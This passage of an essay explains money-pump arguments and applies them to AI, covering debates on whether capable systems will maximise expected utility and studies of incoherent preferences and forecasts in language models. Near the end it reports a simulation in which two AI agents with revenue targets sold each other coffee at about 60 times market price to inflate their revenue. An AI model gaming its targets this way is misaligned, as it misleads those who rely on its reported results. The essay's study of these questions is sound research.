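| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 beans, 2 soup | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 beans, 1 soup | $5 | $4 |

Each week the shopper buys more of whatever is expensive. An arbitrageur who knows this, and has a few tins in stock, can sell him the basket he wants for $5 and buy the other basket from the shop for $4. After two weeks she has the same tins as before and $2 more.

But the shopper has paid what he would have paid in the shop, so he lost nothing by trading with the arbitrageur. Her $2 is what he could have saved by buying the two baskets in the opposite order. He would have missed that saving even if nobody had traded with him, provided he doesn't mind which basket he gets in which week. If guests who love soup visited in the first week, the two baskets weren't interchangeable.

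In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum applied this idea to records of households' food spending. They found many violations of the axioms that purchases should obey if they come from stable preferences, but the amounts an arbitrageur could have extracted were mostly small. After allowing for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. An earlier version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (2010), describes most households as "close to being rational".

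The small sums are also a reason no arbitrageur would bother. She would have to learn each household's plans, store its groceries and deliver them, and her gains from a few tins of soup would hardly cover her costs.

Later work adds up the sums differently. Echenique and colleagues average over all the cycles of trades that an arbitrageur could use. In a comment on their article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that this average is impractical to compute for large data sets. Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the most that an arbitrageur could make from all the purchases together. They prove that this total equals the least that the shopper must have overspent, whatever his tastes, if he adds up the utility of each week's basket. They also show that in the long run the arbitrageur can do just as well without predicting what he will buy each week, if she knows only how often each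 set of prices and each basket comes up.

This total can be positive even for someone with consistent preferences. Suppose a woman buys one tin of beans for $1 in the week before payday and two tins at $2 each in the week after. She spends $5, but would have spent $4 if she had bought two tins in the cheap week and one in the expensive week. Her purchases are consistent with preferring more beans to fewer. She didn't have the money for a second tin when beans were cheap. The extra dollar is the cost of being unable to move money from one week to the other, and a small loan would have saved her most of it.

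## Artificial agents and the links their choices have

Some writers on artificial intelligence use money pumps to predict the choices of very capable AI systems that no one has yet built. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that such systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers, because any other way of choosing would leave them open to exploitation. Yudkowsky later developed the idea.

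Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises. Exploitability is the premise that a series of trades can guarantee a loss to any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory. Avoidance is the premise that artificial general intelligence, by which he means systems roughly as cognitively capable as people, won't be exploitable in this way. These two premises together imply that such systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Informativeness is the premise that knowing this helps us predict what the systems will do. Bales rejects all three premises, although he thinks a weaker argument survives.

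### Whether the theorems exist

The argument from exploitability fails for the continuity axiom, for which even Gustafsson has only "almost" a money pump. Bales doubts that capable systems would avoid that kind of loss. A system designed to promote well-being might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and it would then pay a fixed sum for even the slightest reduction in that risk. A swindler could promise it infinite value for £100. But the system would have to consider whether he was lying and whether it could use the £100 better elsewhere, so it may not be easy to exploit.

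Elliott Thornley made a more sweeping objection in 2023. People who give the argument often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent risks a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another would leave the agent better off in some way it cares about and worse off in none. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none shows this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when we can represent it as maximising expected utility, but their theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems are about losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments aren't theorems, and Thornley thinks agents with incomplete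 preferences can escape them with the policy that protects the shopper with the apple.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Oliver Habryka objected that the theorems are real, that they are plainly about a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems reasonable. Only the last objection affects Thornley's conclusion about AI, because the first two are about what to call a coherence theorem.

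Another commenter offered a theorem about an agent that puts a price on switching from any possible world to any other and never loses money overall on a circle of switches. If the agent would pay to go from world A to world B, and from B to C, then someone would have to pay it to go from C back to A. Thornley accepts this but replies that it rules out only circular preferences, and that expected utility theory requires much more.

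The commenter admits that his theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch, and that one could object that nobody is there to run the pump. The theorem also assumes the linkage premise. The prices add up to a loss only because one agent pays them all in the same currency and each switch starts from the world where the last one ended.

### An agent that only twitches

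Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that even a proof that AI systems will maximise expected utility would tell us little. An agent that just twitches on the ground maximises expected utility if its utility function gives 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else. Shah thinks people probably will build systems that pursue goals, but he doesn't think coherence arguments show it. Bales agrees that Informativeness is false unless we have an independent idea of what the systems value. Maurice raised the same difficulty, since any circle of preferences disappears if the outcomes are described finely enough.

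In her reply for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that behaviour that could be consistent may still come from a system in conflict with itself. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant may have wanted exactly these purchases. But if it only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each choice, it has a reason to change. A price list and a single membership are enough to link the three choices, so no one has to set out to exploit it.

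Grace describes three ways such losses could make AI systems more consistent. A system could correct itself, its makers could correct it, or more consistent systems could outcompete it. She thinks the result would usually be a system that pursues goals more forcefully, because it would stop working against itself. She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

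### Possible, likely and actual exploitation

Exploitability requires only that the trades be possible. Avoidance predicts what developers and competition will produce, so it requires more, and Bales says immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefits. For exploitation to be likely, many others would plausibly have to know the system's preferences, and some of them would have to want to take advantage and have the means to do so. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter must have access to it.

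Bales concedes in a footnote that events could lead a system through a bad series of choices without any exploiter. He thinks this possibility justifies only a limited immunity, which would probably arise naturally. An adversary could search for any weakness, so the case for full immunity depends on adversaries.

Bales doesn't separate likely exploitation from actual exploitation, but the difference matters for Grace's three routes. A developer who foresees an exploiter can correct a system before it loses anything, and a system that foresees one can correct itself. Competition can only eliminate systems that have already lost something, so if the prediction relies on competition, the trades have to happen.

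Immunity to exploitation also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets, and maximising expected utility over very detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, although majority voting can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are orderly. Presumably these circular preferences rarely do companies much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

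A system with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, and its designer will see this as paying to make things worse.

Bales concludes only that pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they are likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This seems right, and it means the prediction depends on how each system is deployed.

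### Separate conversations and shared accounts

The table applies the conditions for a money pump to two ways of deploying a language model in 2026. Its entries are inferred from how the pumps work, not from experiments.

| What the pumps involve | A model answering separate conversations | An agent with memory, an account and regular trading partners |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that carry over between trades | The model keeps nothing | Its stock and contracts carry over |
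| Payments from one purse | Only if its users or operator share one | Its own account |
| An exploiter who controls the order of offers | Possible, but the results may not add up | Possible with a regular partner |
| Knowledge of later offers | Only what the conversation contains | It can learn from earlier dealings |
| Ignoring what it has already turned down | Unavoidable between conversations | Avoidable, if it checks its records |

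The first kind of system gives an exploiter few links to use. He has one advantage over the dean, which is that he can easily learn the model's preferences by asking it the same question a thousand times. But if three users each follow its advice on one swap, they are in the same position as the three professors at three universities.

The second kind of system gives an exploiter many more links to use, but if it records the options it has turned down, it can protect itself as the professor with the good memory does.

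An agent is most exposed when its losses add up but it treats each offer as the only one. This would happen if a company started a new session of a model for every supplier's email and let all the sessions spend from one account. A supplier could then use the standard money pump, which works against agents that choose this way. The company could protect itself by giving each session the record of past trades, without changing the model's preferences.

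### Forecasts from separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much an arbitrageur could make from forecasts given in separate conversations. They showed models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked each question in a new session, to imitate users who share no context. They then computed the set of bets with the highest guaranteed profit at the model's stated probabilities.

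In one especially incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third. An arbitrageur could buy $1 bets on the fall and the rise for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a $1 bet on "either" for 81.67 cents, and make 3.34 cents whatever the stock did. The bookmaker combined bets on Ana and Ben in the same way.

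Andrews and Sarkar's main model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, was the most coherent of 15 models. It would have lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar staked over 100 combinations of stock and day, while the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost almost 20 cents. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, so a developer who only wants better forecasts might end up with a more coherent model too.

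Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, since 95 per cent of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it. The model apparently needed questions whose answers constrain one another to appear together, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students needed to see the totals.

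By contrast, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" greatly increased incoherence, some by a factor of ten or more. A trader who writes the questions can therefore influence the prices, like the consultant who chooses how to describe the health official's programmes.

Nobody could trade at these forecasts, and Andrews and Sarkar present the profits only as a measure of incoherence. But a betting company that used the model to set its odds could lose money.

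Earlier work used a similar measure on smaller groups of questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues check, for example, a model's probabilities for P, for Q given P, and for both together. De Finetti's bets on conditional probability connect the same three probabilities. According to Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues showed that one can improve incoherent forecasts, on average across the events, whatever the outcome.

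### Rankings that shift with the question

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven language models chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries or policies. The researchers fitted a single utility ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88.9 per cent of the time for every model and topic.

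But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset tested, which random noise around a single ranking could not explain. The test used was strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time.

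Both results can be true, because one ranking may predict most choices while the exceptions still follow a pattern. A model can also violate strong stochastic transitivity without having circular preferences. For example, a model that chose A over C only 60 per cent of the time would fail the test, but it would usually choose A over B, B over C and A over C. Whether a model counts as having a ranking also depends on the threshold. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of seven moral principles with two thresholds. A model's choices must agree with a single ranking at least half the time to meet the first, and at least 90 per cent of the time to meet the second. A model whose choices agreed 60 per cent of the time would meet only the first.

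If a model's choices come from several orderings, each of them consistent, the model resembles the accountant more than the professor. An exploiter would have to find out what makes it switch orderings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this picture. The models it covers were coherent about the economic content of their options, but economically irrelevant features also affected their choices. Developers may be able to remove these failures, since they were not fixed properties of the underlying model.

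In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), the wording of the instructions affected how models from four families bid in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder in such an auction does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. The models underbid by 2.67 on average with the ordinary instructions, by 3.44 when the instructions described outcomes as losses, and by 2.51 when they described them as gains. Bidding differently under different wordings is inconsistent, but underbidding is a mistake under any of them, because the bidder loses auctions it would have profited from winning. This happens even if no arbitrageur links its bids.

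A stated ranking is also weaker evidence of exploitability than it seems, because what a model says it prefers may not motivate it, as the title *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* indicates. The dean can't exploit a model that gives circular answers but won't pay for any of the swaps.

### What training can detect

Defenders of the argument from exploitation sometimes reply to Shah that training penalizes an agent for going in circles, because circles waste resources and lower its score. This is true if the whole circle falls within one scored episode. But developers often score episodes separately, so a loss that exists only across episodes may never affect the score.

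Suppose a developer trains a travel assistant on two kinds of episode. In one, a client at work has the Bergen voucher and can pay $1 to swap it for the Athens voucher. In the other, a client at home has the Athens voucher and can pay $1 to swap it for the Bergen voucher. If the people scoring the episodes prefer Athens at work and Bergen at home, both swaps earn high scores. The assistant learns to make both swaps, and no score reflects the $2 that a client would lose each day.

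Suppose the developer scores every episode by the same rule: the money left plus a fixed value for each voucher the agent holds. Let *a* and *b* be the dollar values of the Athens and Bergen vouchers. The first swap changes the score by *a* − *b* − 1 and the second by *b* − *a* − 1. These changes add up to −2, so at least one is negative, and training will discourage that swap. The fixed rule links the two swaps even though they occur in separate episodes and there is no exploiter. Whether a loss across episodes affects training therefore depends on whether the episodes are scored consistently.

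Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a related result for models that learn to predict text. Suppose half of the writers in the training data assert a statement and half deny it. 80 per cent of those who assert it write formally, and 80 per cent of those who deny it write informally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the statement a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A trader can buy a $1 bet on the statement for 20 cents after an informal question and sell the same bet for 80 cents after a formal one, making 60 cents whether or not the statement is true.

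More data or a larger model would not help, since the model already predicts perfectly. Training scores each prediction only against the text that follows, so it never compares two predictions about the same statement. Dragonevskiy considers the objection that the model is right to treat style as evidence, because style in the training data is evidence about the author. He replies that a user's choice of style carries no information about whether the statement is true. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that the two questions mean the same thing, and someone has to decide whether they do before calling the difference an inconsistency.

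In Dragonevskiy's experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the models' probabilities were nearly coherent within one question format, but bets across formats, or on a statement and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. He then added an exploiter to the training by penalising a model for the profit a simulated trader could make from it. This cut the losses on negations by a factor of about 100, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. In the next experiment, adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented this collapse. At 7 billion parameters, however, some of the apparent coherence came from models that were almost certain of nearly everything, since a forecaster who is certain of one outcome can't be Dutch-booked even if he is wrong.

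Isaiah Andrews proposes similar penalties, calculated without a trader, in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Developers can thus link an agent's separate choices themselves, but they have to choose which questions to compare.

### Losses in simulated markets

Bales remarks that people rarely take advantage of one another by exploiting inconsistent preferences. They use force, economic power, false information or better knowledge, and an AI system that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to all of these. So when an artificial agent loses money, we should ask whether an equally informed and equally gullible agent with consistent preferences would have lost it too.

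*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated 600 markets in which customers depend on better-informed experts, varying the market rules and the objective given to the model that set the experts' prices. Under some rules, customers could expect to lose money whatever that objective was. The experts' advantage is that they know more than their customers, whereas a money-pump argument doesn't allow the exploiter to know more than the agent being exploited.

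Simple error is another cause. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers let Claude Opus 4 explore an environment where it could earn and spend coins. It sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, even though it had been told its balance. Rewards also disrupted the preferences it had stated earlier. This is not inconsistent in itself, since a person may like one job better but take another for the pay.

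Agents can trade in a circle without having circular preferences. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), language models run competing coffee businesses over a long period, with stock, money and regular trading partners. When two GPT-6 Astra agents both had a revenue target, they sold each other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so each recorded $30,000 in revenue. They did this in every run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused the same kind of proposal.

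These agents had nearly all the links a money pump needs, and their goods and payments went round in a circle. But neither agent exploited the other. The trades brought both closer to their targets and harmed anyone who relied on the revenue figures.
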